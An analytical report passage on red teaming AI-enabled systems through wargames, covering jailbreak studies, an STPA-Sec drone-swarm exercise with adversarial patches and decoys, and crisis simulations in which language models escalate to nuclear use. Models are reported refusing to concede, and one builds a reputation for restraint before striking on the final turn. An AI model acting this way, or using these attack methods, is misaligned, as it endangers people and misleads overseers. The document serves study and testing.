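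Panfilov and colleagues forecast how human red teamers will fare by treating a person as an attacker with an exam score of 89.8%. The formula predicts that a person would succeed on 91% of requests against a model that scores 60%, 31% against one that scores 89.8%, and 11% against one that scores 95%. They conclude that human red teaming will become less effective as models overtake people.

The forecast depends heavily on using an exam score to measure a person's skill as an attacker. Gray Swan's top participant was a lawyer who was not chosen for his results in a multiple-choice test. People also apply what they learn from one success to other attacks, which the four attack methods mostly do not. Exam scores are an incomplete measure of defence as well. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their scores predicted, probably because of their safety training, and science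 scores were a poor guide to security in Gray Swan's later competition. The UK AI Security Institute's experts still break every system they test, but some systems now take them hours instead of minutes, which fits a gradual decline in human attackers' effectiveness better than a sudden one.

Attackers' success correlated more closely with their scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers rely on persuasion, but note that the correlation does not prove this. Developers who test whether a new model knows dangerous chemistry may also need to test how well it can persuade other models.

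More recent attackers can reason at length before they write. Financial Express' *Can AI hack AI?* describes a study in *Nature Communications* in which four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, held conversations with nine targets. The overall jailbreak rate was 97.14%. According to the article, this figure applies only to those models and conditions.

If the gap in capability matters as much as Panfilov and colleagues found, a system can become less secure without changing. Its developer may have tested it in January with the best attacking model available, but by June anyone may be able to download a better one, remove its safety training and run the same loop. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend that developers retest released systems whenever a much stronger open-weight model appears.

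## Wargames that test a particular AI-enabled system

An automated attacker needs a working target that it can query many times. Designers often have to choose a system's defences before they have built it, and some finished systems are too dangerous or expensive to attack for real. For example, an army that wants drones to guard a base would like to know, before buying any, how intruders might fool them. A wargame lets people attack the plan instead. In *Wargaming and red-teaming*, a presentation from the research organisation RAND Europe, Zwarts treats wargaming as a substitute for experiments that nobody can run, such as dropping bombs on armies and factories.

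### How a wargame works

*Cyber-Physical War Gaming* (2017) describes plans for a wargame in which a red team of hackers tries to stop an automated industrial process, while a blue team of security analysts tries to keep the plant and the company's network running. A neutral white team sets up the game, trains the players if necessary, observes them and scores both sides. The hackers would be moderately skilled and lack a government's resources, so a blue win would be weak evidence that the plant could withstand an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

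Each side knows things that the other does not. In one set of rules from the website Professional Wargaming, every team has objectives that the other teams cannot see. Hidden information keeps the blue team from preparing for the exact attack that is coming. It also makes the red team spend time finding out what it faces, as a real attacker would.

Play usually proceeds in turns. Suppose a port uses AI software to choose which containers to inspect. The red team wants to smuggle weapons through and splits them among three shippers with clean records. The blue team, unaware of this, decides how many extra containers its inspectors will open at random. The white team works out what happens from both decisions and tells each side only what it would see. Blue may learn that the inspectors found nothing. On the next turn, red can use the same route again or change it in case it is a trap.

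Working out what happens is called adjudication. The white team may roll dice against a table of probabilities, run a computer simulation or rely on experts' judgement. Adjudication resembles judging a jailbreak test, but it is harder because the white team often has to decide how a system would have behaved instead of reading an answer that the model actually gave.

In a debrief after the last turn, the players compare what they knew and intended. This can reveal weaknesses that the result doesn't show. For example, the port may have caught the weapons only because an inspector happened to open the right container, in which case the software failed even though blue won.

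### From losses to attacks

Players can use STPA-Sec to search for attacks systematically. If they only brainstormed, they would have little idea of what they had left out. STPA-Sec is the security version of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use to find hazards in complex systems. According to *SAMD* (2026), a paper on attacks against medical devices, analysts have applied STPA-Sec to autonomous vehicles and medical equipment.

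A column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, explains the reasoning behind STPA. Older methods treat an accident as a chain of events that starts with a broken part or a human error. In a system with a lot of software, parts that each work as designed can still cause an accident by interacting badly. STPA therefore looks at the person or program that controls each process. This controller gives commands based on its picture of the situation, and if that picture is wrong, following the correct procedure can do harm. An air-defence crew that mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy will fire on it, whether the mistake came from a faulty radar or a deliberate trick.

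The analysis starts with losses, the outcomes that the system's owner cannot accept. The analysts then list hazards, the conditions that can lead to those losses, and draw a diagram of the controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive. Next they look for unsafe control actions. These fall into four kinds, which a drone guarding a base can illustrate:

- The drone gives a command or signal that causes a hazard, such as an alert that sends guards after a friendly patrol.
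- It fails to give one that the base needs, such as an alert about an intruder.
- It gives one too early, too late or in the wrong order, such as an alert after the intruder has left.
- It stops an action too soon or continues it too long, for example by circling a harmless object while someone climbs the fence elsewhere.

In the last step, the analysts identify what could cause each unsafe control action. STPA considers accidents, and STPA-Sec adds deliberate attacks. For the drone, the loss might be a failure to defend the base, the hazard might be an undetected intruder, and the unsafe control action might be a missing alert. Fog could cause the missing alert by accident, or an intruder could cause it deliberately by using a disguise.

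The list of losses is short, and a reviewer can trace every attack on the final list back to one of them, which makes gaps easier to see. The column acknowledges that nobody can prove such a list complete. Its main argument for the method is that defenders have more control over their own design than over their enemies. For instance, a drone that can navigate without satellite signals is safer whether it faces a jammer, a broken antenna or an attack nobody has predicted.

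### Two teams analyse a drone swarm

In March 2026, Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute presented a wargame in which both sides used this kind of analysis (*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*). The exercise was partly a response to the criticism by Sinha and colleagues that AI red teams test the model and neglect the system around it.

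The system in the game was a drone swarm that watches the perimeter of a military base under one person's supervision. The operator tells an AI agent what the swarm should achieve. The agent uses software tools to send the drones on missions, and a flight control system turns these into movements. A computer vision model looks for people and objects in the sensor data. Status reports and alerts go back to the operator.

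The blue team had the design, while the red team had to work with incomplete knowledge of it. Walsh and colleagues adapted the method for the attackers:

| Step | Blue team | Red team |
|---|---|---|
| Set the purpose | List the losses and hazards to prevent | Choose losses and hazards to cause |
| Describe the controls | Draw the system's control structure | Work out what any system with this job must do |
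| Find unsafe control actions | Look for those that could lead to a hazard | Do the same without knowing the full design |
| Find attacks | Predict attacks, and favour defences that work against several | Devise attacks, favour those that would work on many designs, and plan the scouting they need |

Both teams listed the same four losses in a different order. Blue put death or injury first, then damage to equipment, failure to defend the base, and loss of sensitive information. Red began with loss of sensitive information and failure to defend the base. The order is not described as a ranking in the slides. If it was one, the difference matters, because a defender who puts most effort into preventing collisions may leave the information the attacker wants poorly protected.

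The teams also found most of the same hazards, such as collisions, missed intruders and the capture of a drone. But the red team listed one that the blue team had missed, a drone that becomes uncontrollable. The blue team had the design, so at least some omissions in such an analysis do not come from a lack of information.

Red filled gaps in its knowledge of blue's system by inferring the design from the job. Any drone patrol must plan a mission, avoid obstacles, turn the plan into actions, keep the aircraft stable and on its route, and recognise what it should report. Blue's system turned out to have all five responsibilities. This is evidence that keeping a design secret offers limited protection, although an outsider would find it harder to guess the workings of a system with a less familiar job.

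### Three ways to prevent an alert

Walsh and colleagues describe three of red's attacks in detail. All three aim to cause the same unsafe control action, in which the drone issues no alert when an unidentified person is present.

In the first attack, the intruders dressed as the base's own troops. Red reasoned that the system must have some way of ignoring friendly forces, since it could not raise an alarm every time a friendly soldier walked past. The attack failed because Blue had planned for its troops to carry AprilTags, printed square patterns that a camera can read, so a uniform alone would not fool the drone.

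That defence is less secure than it sounds, because a printed pattern is easy to photograph and copy. An adaptive attacker who failed with a uniform would probably look at the tags next, though Walsh and colleagues do not describe a second attempt. The defence works against the attack that red proposed, but blue would still need to consider copied or stolen tags.

The second attack uses an adversarial patch, a printed pattern designed to make a vision model fail. The model might miss an intruder wearing one, even though a human guard would easily see them. Blue considered two defences: training the model on such patches, and processing the camera's images to make patches less effective. Nobody could settle by discussion whether these would work, because that depends on the particular model and probably also on distance, light and camera angle. So Walsh and colleagues recorded that the question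 required practical red teaming.

In the third attack, red creates an ambiguous sign away from the real intrusion. The drone is supposed to investigate such signs automatically, so it leaves its planned route and the intruders cross behind it. Blue had no defence, and the attack succeeded.

This is the most instructive of the three because the drone does what its designers wanted. The intruders get in even if the vision model classifies every image correctly and the agent follows every instruction, so a test of either model alone would not reveal the problem. Sending a second drone may not cover the gap, because red's list also contains an attack that makes two drones investigate at once.

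### What the count of 21 attacks means

Red proposed 21 attacks, of which Walsh and colleagues considered 20 relevant to blue's system. Blue had not anticipated 11 of them. Ten of the 21 succeeded at least partly, apparently three fully and seven partly, and the other 11 failed. The published list contains only 20 attacks, with no explanation in the slides for the difference.

The ten successes out of 21 are red's ideas that someone judged would work. Nobody flew a drone or attacked a model, so the figure is not an attack success rate in the usual sense. Walsh and colleagues do not report how many people played, who judged the outcomes or what "partly" successful required. Different judges could easily have counted several more or several fewer successes.

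Blue's record of anticipating attacks is more informative, since it depends less on guessing how the system would behave. Blue had foreseen 10 of the 21 attacks on red's list, or 48%. Capture–recapture would treat this as an estimate of the share of all possible attacks that blue had foreseen. Even if red's list were a random sample, it is so short that the 95% range would run from about 28% to 68%. The true share is probably below 48%, because both teams used versions of the same method and probably overlooked some of the same attacks.

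The published totals also don't show how many of the unforeseen attacks succeeded. If most of them did, and most of the foreseen attacks failed, predicting attacks would look very worthwhile. The totals show only that at least one unforeseen attack failed, since 11 were unforeseen and only 10 attacks had any success. That one could be the attack that was not relevant.

Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec leads red teams to consider the whole system. The list of attacks fits this conclusion, since only about a quarter aim directly at an AI model, for example by planting instructions where the drones will see them. The rest involve things such as navigation, batteries, bad weather, thin wires in the flight path, and an operator who receives too many alerts to deal with. But a drone has far more physical targets than a chatbot, and a red team might have thought to target the battery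 even without STPA-Sec.

The exercise had no comparison team working without STPA-Sec, so it cannot show how much the method helped or whether it enables a blue team to anticipate attacks. The column in Communications of the ACM promised that by spring 2014 there would be a formal comparison with red teams using older methods. A modest first step would be to repeat the drone exercise with one pair of teams using STPA-Sec and another pair brainstorming freely.

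### When the rules contain the AI's performance

An earlier wargame had much more detailed rules, but these also supplied the answers to some of the questions a red team would ask. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) at the RAND Corporation adapted a commercial tabletop game to represent armoured vehicles without crews. Players fought two battles between a US and a Russian company, a unit of perhaps a hundred soldiers.

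Keller (2021), in the trade magazine *Military & Aerospace Electronics*, describes two wargame battles in which the American side had robots and the Russian side had conventional vehicles. People operated the robots remotely in one battle, and AI controlled them in the other, which was set in the 2030s.

Remotely operated vehicles had disadvantages that the other side could easily exploit. An enemy could jam the link to their operators or destroy the crewed control vehicle they depended on, which effectively disabled them. Players used the robots as armed scouts, and often openly as bait.

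The designers had written the vehicles' abilities and weaknesses into the rules, including their vulnerability to jamming, so the harm jamming did to the remotely operated vehicles partly reflected the designers' own assumptions. If the rules give a fully autonomous vehicle a 90% chance of identifying a target correctly, players can learn what happens to a company that owns such vehicles, but not whether 90% is right, or that the vision model fails whenever the target stands in front of a particular kind of fence.

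In the journal version of the study, Tarraf and colleagues (2025) explain that the vehicles could find, identify and attack targets without human involvement, which the US Army did not plan to allow. The rules were based only in part on the Army's plans, and the researchers thought future work could make the play and the treatment of AI more realistic.

The players' behaviour is better evidence because the designers did not write it into the rules. Using an expensive robot as bait, for example, was the players' own idea. Throughout the games, players discussed what the vehicles could do and changed how they used them. They also identified limits that engineers would have to reduce before a commander was likely to accept the vehicles. Tarraf and colleagues therefore see such games mainly as a way for soldiers and engineers to agree on what a future system must do. A red team can use them to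 learn which failures would matter most in battle, but not how likely those failures are.

Even the behaviour depends on the rest of the scenario. The Russian side could stay in one place because reconnaissance and artillery were relatively limited. More of either might have forced it to move, which might have changed how much the robots' weaknesses mattered.

### Real decision aids, but no attack on them

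Since 2025 the US Air Force has tested working AI software with the people who would use it. In its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), air battle managers and software companies work together for about two weeks. The developers watch crews work without help, build tools for them, and then compare crews with and without the tools. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that the first sprint finished in June 2025.

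In the second, seven teams built software to choose the best available weapon against a target. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

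A large number of options helps only if the crew can tell the good ones from the bad. If 70% of 6,000 recommendations are valid, 1,800 are not. Even at 90%, 600 are bad, far more than a crew could check in the hour it took to produce them. An attacker who can make a bad option look attractive could hide it among the many other bad ones.

The third sprint, in September 2025, dealt with whole plans, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable. The comparison favours the software because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance, and the paper does not give the number of plans or explain who judged them. Still, the difference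 in speed is large enough that it is unlikely to be an artefact.

The main limitation for red teaming is that these accounts describe no attempt to attack the tools. The 97% figure applies when no one is trying to deceive the software. An opponent might try to falsify the position of a refuelling aircraft or hide a missile battery, and the resulting plan could look sensible. Staff introduced bad weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. They could have introduced corrupted data in much the same way and counted how often the software or the crew detected it.

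The Air Force also reported that its team saw no hallucinations, the confident errors that language models sometimes produce. By the 3/n rule, 300 plans without an error would leave room for an error rate of up to 1%, but Henley does not report how many plans the team checked. Plausible errors are also easy to miss. One officer was sceptical at first but came to trust the software more after seeing that some of its plans were about 80% right. Such trust saves time when the software works properly, but it also makes the crew less likely to question a plan that an enemy has influenced.

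The work continued in 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions in a related experiment. In a later DASH, a member of the Space Force led the crew. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes government-owned software that lets competing companies' tools run in the same test environment. A red team could use such an environment to feed every tool the same false data, which would compare them more fairly than separate tests.

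*Validation of Information Fusion* (2016) describes an older experiment that used simulated city battles against human opponents to test RAID, a program that advised a commander. The commander had RAID in place of a staff in some games and a human staff in others. Five or six retired officers, trained to play the enemy, used ambushes, decoys and civilian spies. The organisers kept these officers physically apart from the other side and did not tell them whether the commander had RAID or a human staff.

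The comparison was fair because the red officers did not know about the program and so could not try harder against it. But they also could not set out to exploit its weaknesses. An army that wants to know both whether a decision aid helps and whether an enemy can manipulate it would need two sets of games, one in which red does not know the aid is there and another in which red knows as much about it as a well-informed enemy would.

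### How far to trust the result of a game

Goldblum and Reddie, who study nuclear security at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguish three uses of wargames in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (2023). A teaching game helps students or officers understand an idea such as deterrence. An exploratory game lets experts work through a situation and notice what matters. An analytical game collects data to answer a specific question, such as whether hypersonic weapons make war more likely. Goldblum and Reddie think people often treat exploratory games as analytical ones.

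Most traditional games are played only once, and a single game may not show the most likely course of events. If a decoy draws the drones away in 30% of plays, a single game has a 70% chance of not showing the problem. It takes nine games to have a better than 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Comparing two designs takes many more games. Suppose intruders get through in 30% of games against the original swarm and 10% against an improved one. A study would need about 60 games with each design, or 120 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Few armies will bring officers and engineers together that many times to compare two designs.

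The white team's assumptions can also cause errors. If its members believe that adversarial patches rarely work outdoors, attacks with patches will fail in the game even if they would work at the real fence. Goldblum and Reddie add that a sponsor may want the game to justify a programme it already favours. This could affect the result without any cheating if the white team gives the sponsor's system the benefit of the doubt in a few close decisions.

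The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, a large US military exercise in which Lieutenant General Paul Van Riper commanded the red forces. Early in the exercise, his side sank much of the blue fleet in a surprise attack with missiles and small boats. The organisers restored the ships and continued, and Van Riper later complained that they had restricted red's choices so that blue would win.

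Restoring the fleet was defensible, because thousands of people had gathered for weeks of planned activity and stopping after the first battle would have wasted most of it. The harm came from mixing practice with testing. A commander can restart an exercise to give the troops more practice, but the first result should still count as a finding about the fleet's weakness. Similarly, if the red team disables an AI-enabled system's drones on the first turn, the organisers can switch them back on to test the rest of the design, as long as they put the first turn's result at the top of the report.

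Researchers can rarely check a wargame against reality, because most of the wars they simulate never happen. *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) describes how RAND researchers who had spent up to eight years designing and running games about Russia met after the 2022 invasion to examine what the war meant for their work. The war was only an indirect check, because most of the games had been about defending the Baltic states. The designers of a drone patrol can check their game more directly, by building a fence and sending someone over it.

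Goldblum and Reddie want analytical wargames to be run as experiments. Organisers would assign players at random to games with and without the factor under study, keep everything else the same, repeat both versions and publish the design so that others can check the result. Goldblum, Reddie and their colleagues did this with a game called SIGNAL, in which they varied the weapons available to each player. The results gave some support to the theory that low-yield nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely.

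Controlled experiments limit red teaming because players can take only the actions that the designers have provided for. Otherwise, the games would not be comparable. A fixed menu of actions might leave out ideas like the decoy attack on the drones. An organiser could first run a few open games to collect ideas, then include the best ones in a stricter game and run it repeatedly.

Software may make wargames quicker to repeat. In an exercise described in Small Wars Journal (2026), two groups of 16 officer-students used AI to help plan and play, and together completed nine turns in less than three hours. Groups working without AI completed one or two each. The software also simulated each turn hundreds of times, varying the luck of battle within the turn but not the players' choices. These simulations could not show what a different opponent would have tried, so the article overstates the amount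 of play when it counts the nine turns as equal to 900.

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory is working on games in which a language model can take any player's place, and hopes that users will eventually run many repetitions on their own computers. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes a first trial of people and AI working together throughout a wargame. More games would reduce the influence of luck, but they would not correct a wrong assumption about how well the drones can see, so the results could be precise and still wrong.

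The best argument for small, unrepeated games is that they produce hypotheses for technical tests. Goldblum and Reddie accept this use, and Walsh and colleagues list it among their findings. Each of the three attacks on the drones calls for a different test. Engineers can check whether the system accepts a copied tag. They can have people walk past the cameras wearing printed adversarial patches, at different distances and times of day. A flight simulator may be enough to measure how long decoys leave a stretch of fence unwatched.

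These tests can also improve the next game. If the camera misses a person wearing a patch on 40 of 100 passes, the white team can use that rate instead of arguing about what would happen. Tests that begin with the game's list will miss any attack that no player thought of. Zwarts suggests comparing how different approaches by a red team play out. For the drone base, the organizers could give the same description to a second red team, perhaps one that includes a poacher or a burglar, and count how many of its attacks are new.

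## Crisis games with AI models as players, and with officials facing AI failures

In the drone-swarm game, people played both the attackers and the defenders of an AI-enabled system. Researchers have also made AI models the players, usually as leaders in an international crisis, to see what they choose under pressure. Other organisers describe an AI failure to officials and ask what they would do, to test whether they would have the authority, information and plans they need. These last two kinds of game can't measure how often a deployed system fails, because the organisers decide in advance that there will be a crisis.

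### Eight copies of one model

The early games used models that are now obsolete. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same language model each run an invented country for 14 turns. Each turn, every copy wrote private notes and then chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. A separate model summarised the consequences before the next turn. The researchers tested five models from three starting points (no recent conflict, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

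How rare nuclear strikes look depends on whether they are counted per action or per run. When GPT-3.5 controlled the countries from the peaceful start, only about 0.2% of its actions were nuclear strikes. But each run contained hundreds of actions, so there were 1.2 strikes per run on average, perhaps concentrated in a few very violent runs. GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none in 30 runs each, which by the 3/n rule is still consistent with nuclear use in up to about 10% of such runs. The run is the right unit here because the eight countries in it share a model and react to one another.

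The researchers also tested GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7% of its actions were nuclear strikes, and it ended one justification with "We have it! Let's use it." The contrast with GPT-4 suggests that this training matters a lot, although GPT-4-Base was also given less of the game's history because it could process less text.

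By Rivera and colleagues' scoring, all five models escalated at the start and none de-escalated significantly afterwards. The scoring adds 60 points for a nuclear strike and subtracts 2 for a de-escalating action, so 30 such actions cancel one strike. The researchers also tried two other scales and describe the study as a proof of concept.

Models can also break the laws of war without using nuclear weapons. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 crisis simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%.

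### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal announcing what it would do and a private action, which could be different. Both models chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw a description of each action but not the score that Payne used to rank it. Payne also simulated accidents by having the program occasionally replace a model's action with a more aggressive one. Only that model could tell that the change was unintended.

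At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95%). In 76% of the games, the crisis reached threats of a strategic strike, which would hit the enemy's homeland. Payne gives a separate figure, also 95%, for games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting their forces on alert, whether or not they used a weapon.

The 95% figure for tactical use is the share of games with at least one strike, and the average game had about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each choice had an independent 9% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 95% of games this long would include at least one. The real choices were not independent, since one strike makes another more likely, but the calculation shows that a model could contribute to this result while choosing something else most of the time.

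All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, an accident escalated GPT-5.2's choice, which was a final nuclear warning in one game and a large but limited nuclear campaign in the other. Payne counts both accidents as nuclear war in the totals, so the 95% may also include some tactical strikes that no model chose.

In more than 600 choices, no model gave ground, even when it was losing, although the list included eight ways to do so, from a minimal concession to complete surrender. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may have taught models to escalate but not to capitulate. The rules may also have discouraged concessions, because every game had a winner and a late threat could turn a defeat into a victory. In one game, Claude was well ahead on turn 11 of 12 when GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won outright.

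Deadlines seem to have made a large difference to GPT-5.2. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. If its six wins had been spread at random over the 12 games, the chance of all six being in deadline games would be about 3%. Its median peak escalation score also rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) to 900 (beyond a strategic threat). But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, such as a threat to the regime's survival, and Payne acknowledges that these may explain some of the change.

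For testers, when a model escalates matters as much as how often it does. In one 19-turn game, GPT-5.2 built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns, then ordered multiple nuclear strikes on the last. A tester who stopped after turn 18 would have recorded the model as fairly cautious.

### When the players set their own goals

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected similar escalation but did not see it at first. The two analysts work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which does research for the US nuclear weapons programme. In their game, two nuclear powers called Red and Blue had a long-standing border dispute. The AI players set their own goals and wrote their own moves instead of picking them from a list.

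In the first version, the players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives, rather than the character of the models, may cause the escalation. They also say that their evidence cannot settle the question, because they ran each version only a few times. If a version were run three times and stayed peaceful each time, the true rate of nuclear use could still be as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. But if the true rate were 95%, as in Payne's games, three peaceful runs in a row would happen only about once in 8,000 tries. Even a few peaceful runs are therefore good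 evidence that the two games produce different behaviour.

Repeating the same versions more often would not explain why. League and Dawson's first two versions differed from Payne's games by letting players choose their own goals and moves. There were probably other differences, since Payne also used accidents, deadlines and different scenarios, and League and Dawson do not name their model. The third version shows that AI players can escalate without a list of moves that includes a nuclear strike. But if Red kept its new weapons from the second version, the order to win may have led to nuclear use only because Red was also better armed.

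Payne's results suggest that behavior depends on both the model and the scenario. In a scenario about defending an ally, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals, while Claude and Gemini reached strategic threats within 16 turns. Since the scenario was the same, the models must account for much of the difference, though each pairing played only one game, so chance may have contributed. GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently across scenarios, which a fixed character cannot explain.

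League and Dawson propose an experiment that would separate some of these causes. Researchers would keep one version of one model and one scenario, and vary only whether the players choose from a list and whether they receive a goal. With 100 runs of each of the four combinations, they would probably detect a difference as large as nuclear use in 50% of runs versus 30%. AI players can finish those 400 runs in hours.

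A thousand runs with one model can measure its bias very precisely, but they cannot show whether other models share that bias or whether people would have behaved the same way. League and Dawson therefore want later studies to compare several models and to check AI players against human ones.

They also want to know when a model works out a move and when it repeats history. In a set of Napoleonic games, they found that France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game. To find where the repetition stops, researchers could start with a real historical situation and change it gradually until the model's choices change too. This matters for crisis games because the next crisis is unlikely to match a past one.

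### A model plays Russia against NATO officers

George Mason University's National Security Institute tested whether a model could play the enemy convincingly against people. In November 2025, ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 defence attachés and other senior military representatives from NATO countries. The game had five turns and covered about 24 hours of an invented crisis (Wolfe, 2026, *Playing the Adversary*).

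The crisis began when Russia, protected by its Northern Fleet, anchored a drilling platform near Svalbard in waters where Norway has the economic rights. When Norway tried to board and inspect the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships to block the approach, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic oil. At the same time, it ordered deniable underwater operations and staged video that made the boarding look like aggression. The NATO players then disagreed about whether to keep pressing or to hold back for fear of losing the public argument.

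The attachés and a group of outside experts on Russia recognised the model's mixture of legal claims, pressure and deniable action as typical of Russia, but many found its play too rational. The model never made a direct nuclear threat or took a disproportionate risk. Some of its moves, such as a proposal for a UN conference on the Arctic environment, also lacked a clear purpose.

The instructions probably explain much of this caution. The prompt gave the model a scoring formula that penalised escalation, taking account of possible NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. It also gave weights to Russian institutions but did not describe how President Putin takes risks. The model's restraint is therefore weak evidence of how it would act without the formula.

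Experts' opinions are also a limited test of realism. No human team played Russia in the same scenario, so nobody knows whether the experts would have found people more convincing. A fairer test would give them unlabelled moves written by the model and by human specialists. For red teaming, predictability may be a bigger problem than politeness. Participants noticed that the model sometimes kept up the pressure whatever NATO did, and a blue team that practises against such an opponent may learn to beat that pattern.

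The four studies differ in so many ways that their results are hard to compare directly:

| Study | Players | Moves | Goals or incentives | Nuclear outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Eight copies of one model | From a list of 27 | Written national aims, some of them in conflict | None with GPT-4 or Claude 2; about 7% of actions with GPT-4-Base |
| Payne | Two models, or two copies of one | From a list of 30 | Victory, sometimes by a deadline | Tactical use in 95% of games |
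| League and Dawson, first two versions | AI players as Red and Blue | Free | Chosen by the players | Demonstrations in the first version, no war in either |
| League and Dawson, third version | AI players as Red and Blue | Free | Red must settle the dispute on its terms | Nuclear use |
| Wolfe | One model against 15 people | Free, but combined into one national decision per turn | A formula that penalised escalation | No direct nuclear threat |

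### The objection to games without people

Some wargame designers think that games between models miss the point of wargaming. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, call it a "category error". For them, a wargame is a way to study human judgement under pressure, when people know too little and face an opponent. Much of the value comes from the debrief, where players explain what they noticed, what they ignored and how they argued with their team. A game between models provides data about models, but it cannot show how presidents and generals, who are still likely to be in charge, would behave in a nuclear crisis.

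Panda and Reddie are not surprised that models escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because a threat deters only if the enemy believes it. Officials express their doubts in private, so few of those doubts end up in the models' training data.

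This explanation is plausible but incomplete. GPT-4-Base often used nuclear weapons and GPT-4 never did, although both had presumably learned from much the same text. League and Dawson's players also avoided war until the goal changed. Panda and Reddie acknowledge that it is hard to know how a model weighs its training text.

League and Dawson agree that games between models reveal little about people, but they still consider them wargames. They argue that if governments take advice from AI, the advice becomes part of how governments make decisions, and somebody should study it. This argument is convincing for red teaming, because a defence ministry that plans to consult a model wants to know how that model behaves, just as a bank wants to know whether its chatbot can be tricked.

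A game between models leaves out the person who receives the advice. An experienced officer might reject a reckless suggestion, or accept it because there are only two minutes to decide. Rivera and colleagues worry that people will come to rely on such advice and follow it with little thought. None of the games above tested whether they do. An organiser could test it by giving the same crisis to several teams of officials, some with an AI adviser and some without, and having the adviser recommend escalation at a set moment.

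Panda and Reddie would use models mainly to support human players. A model could draft scenarios, prepare answers to players' likely questions, and search hundreds of pages of debrief notes for patterns. These uses make games cheaper to run and don't require the model to reproduce a head of state's reasoning.

*Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 studies of AI in wargames and calls for more safety research on language models in open-ended games, which are the hardest to test thoroughly because nobody can list in advance everything a player might do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that there is not yet a way to verify whether an advanced model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation in military use. The games are consistent with that assessment, since they can show that a model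 sometimes chooses nuclear war in a particular game, but a model that behaves well in one game may not do so in the next.

### Rehearsing the response to an attack on AI

When officials are the players, the AI system's behaviour is scripted and the exercise tests what they can do about it. On June 13, 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies about AI security incidents. *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024), a notice from WaterISAC, a group that shares security information among water utilities, reports that the exercise lasted four hours and included more than 50 AI experts from government and industry.

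The participants worked through a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system, discussing who would tell whom, what they could share and how companies and agencies would work together. The scenario had three parts, each with new events, discussion questions and a list of outcomes the organisers hoped for. Such a list helps a facilitator cover everything in four hours, but it also makes surprises less likely than they would be against a red team.

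CISA planned to turn the lessons into a playbook, a guide to how government and companies should cooperate in such an incident. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, a second exercise tested a draft with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. Like the retest at the end of a good red-team engagement, this exercise let participants check whether the proposed remedy worked before anyone needed it.

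The clearest results are the draft playbook and the published scenario, which other organisations can use for their own exercises. WaterISAC encouraged its members to do so. CISA described the aims of the two exercises but did not report which procedures failed or what the second exercise changed in the draft, so outsiders cannot tell from its account whether companies would now respond faster. CISA could measure this by timing how long a warning from one company takes to reach the others, in one exercise with the playbook and another without it.

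### Officials face an attack with no known author

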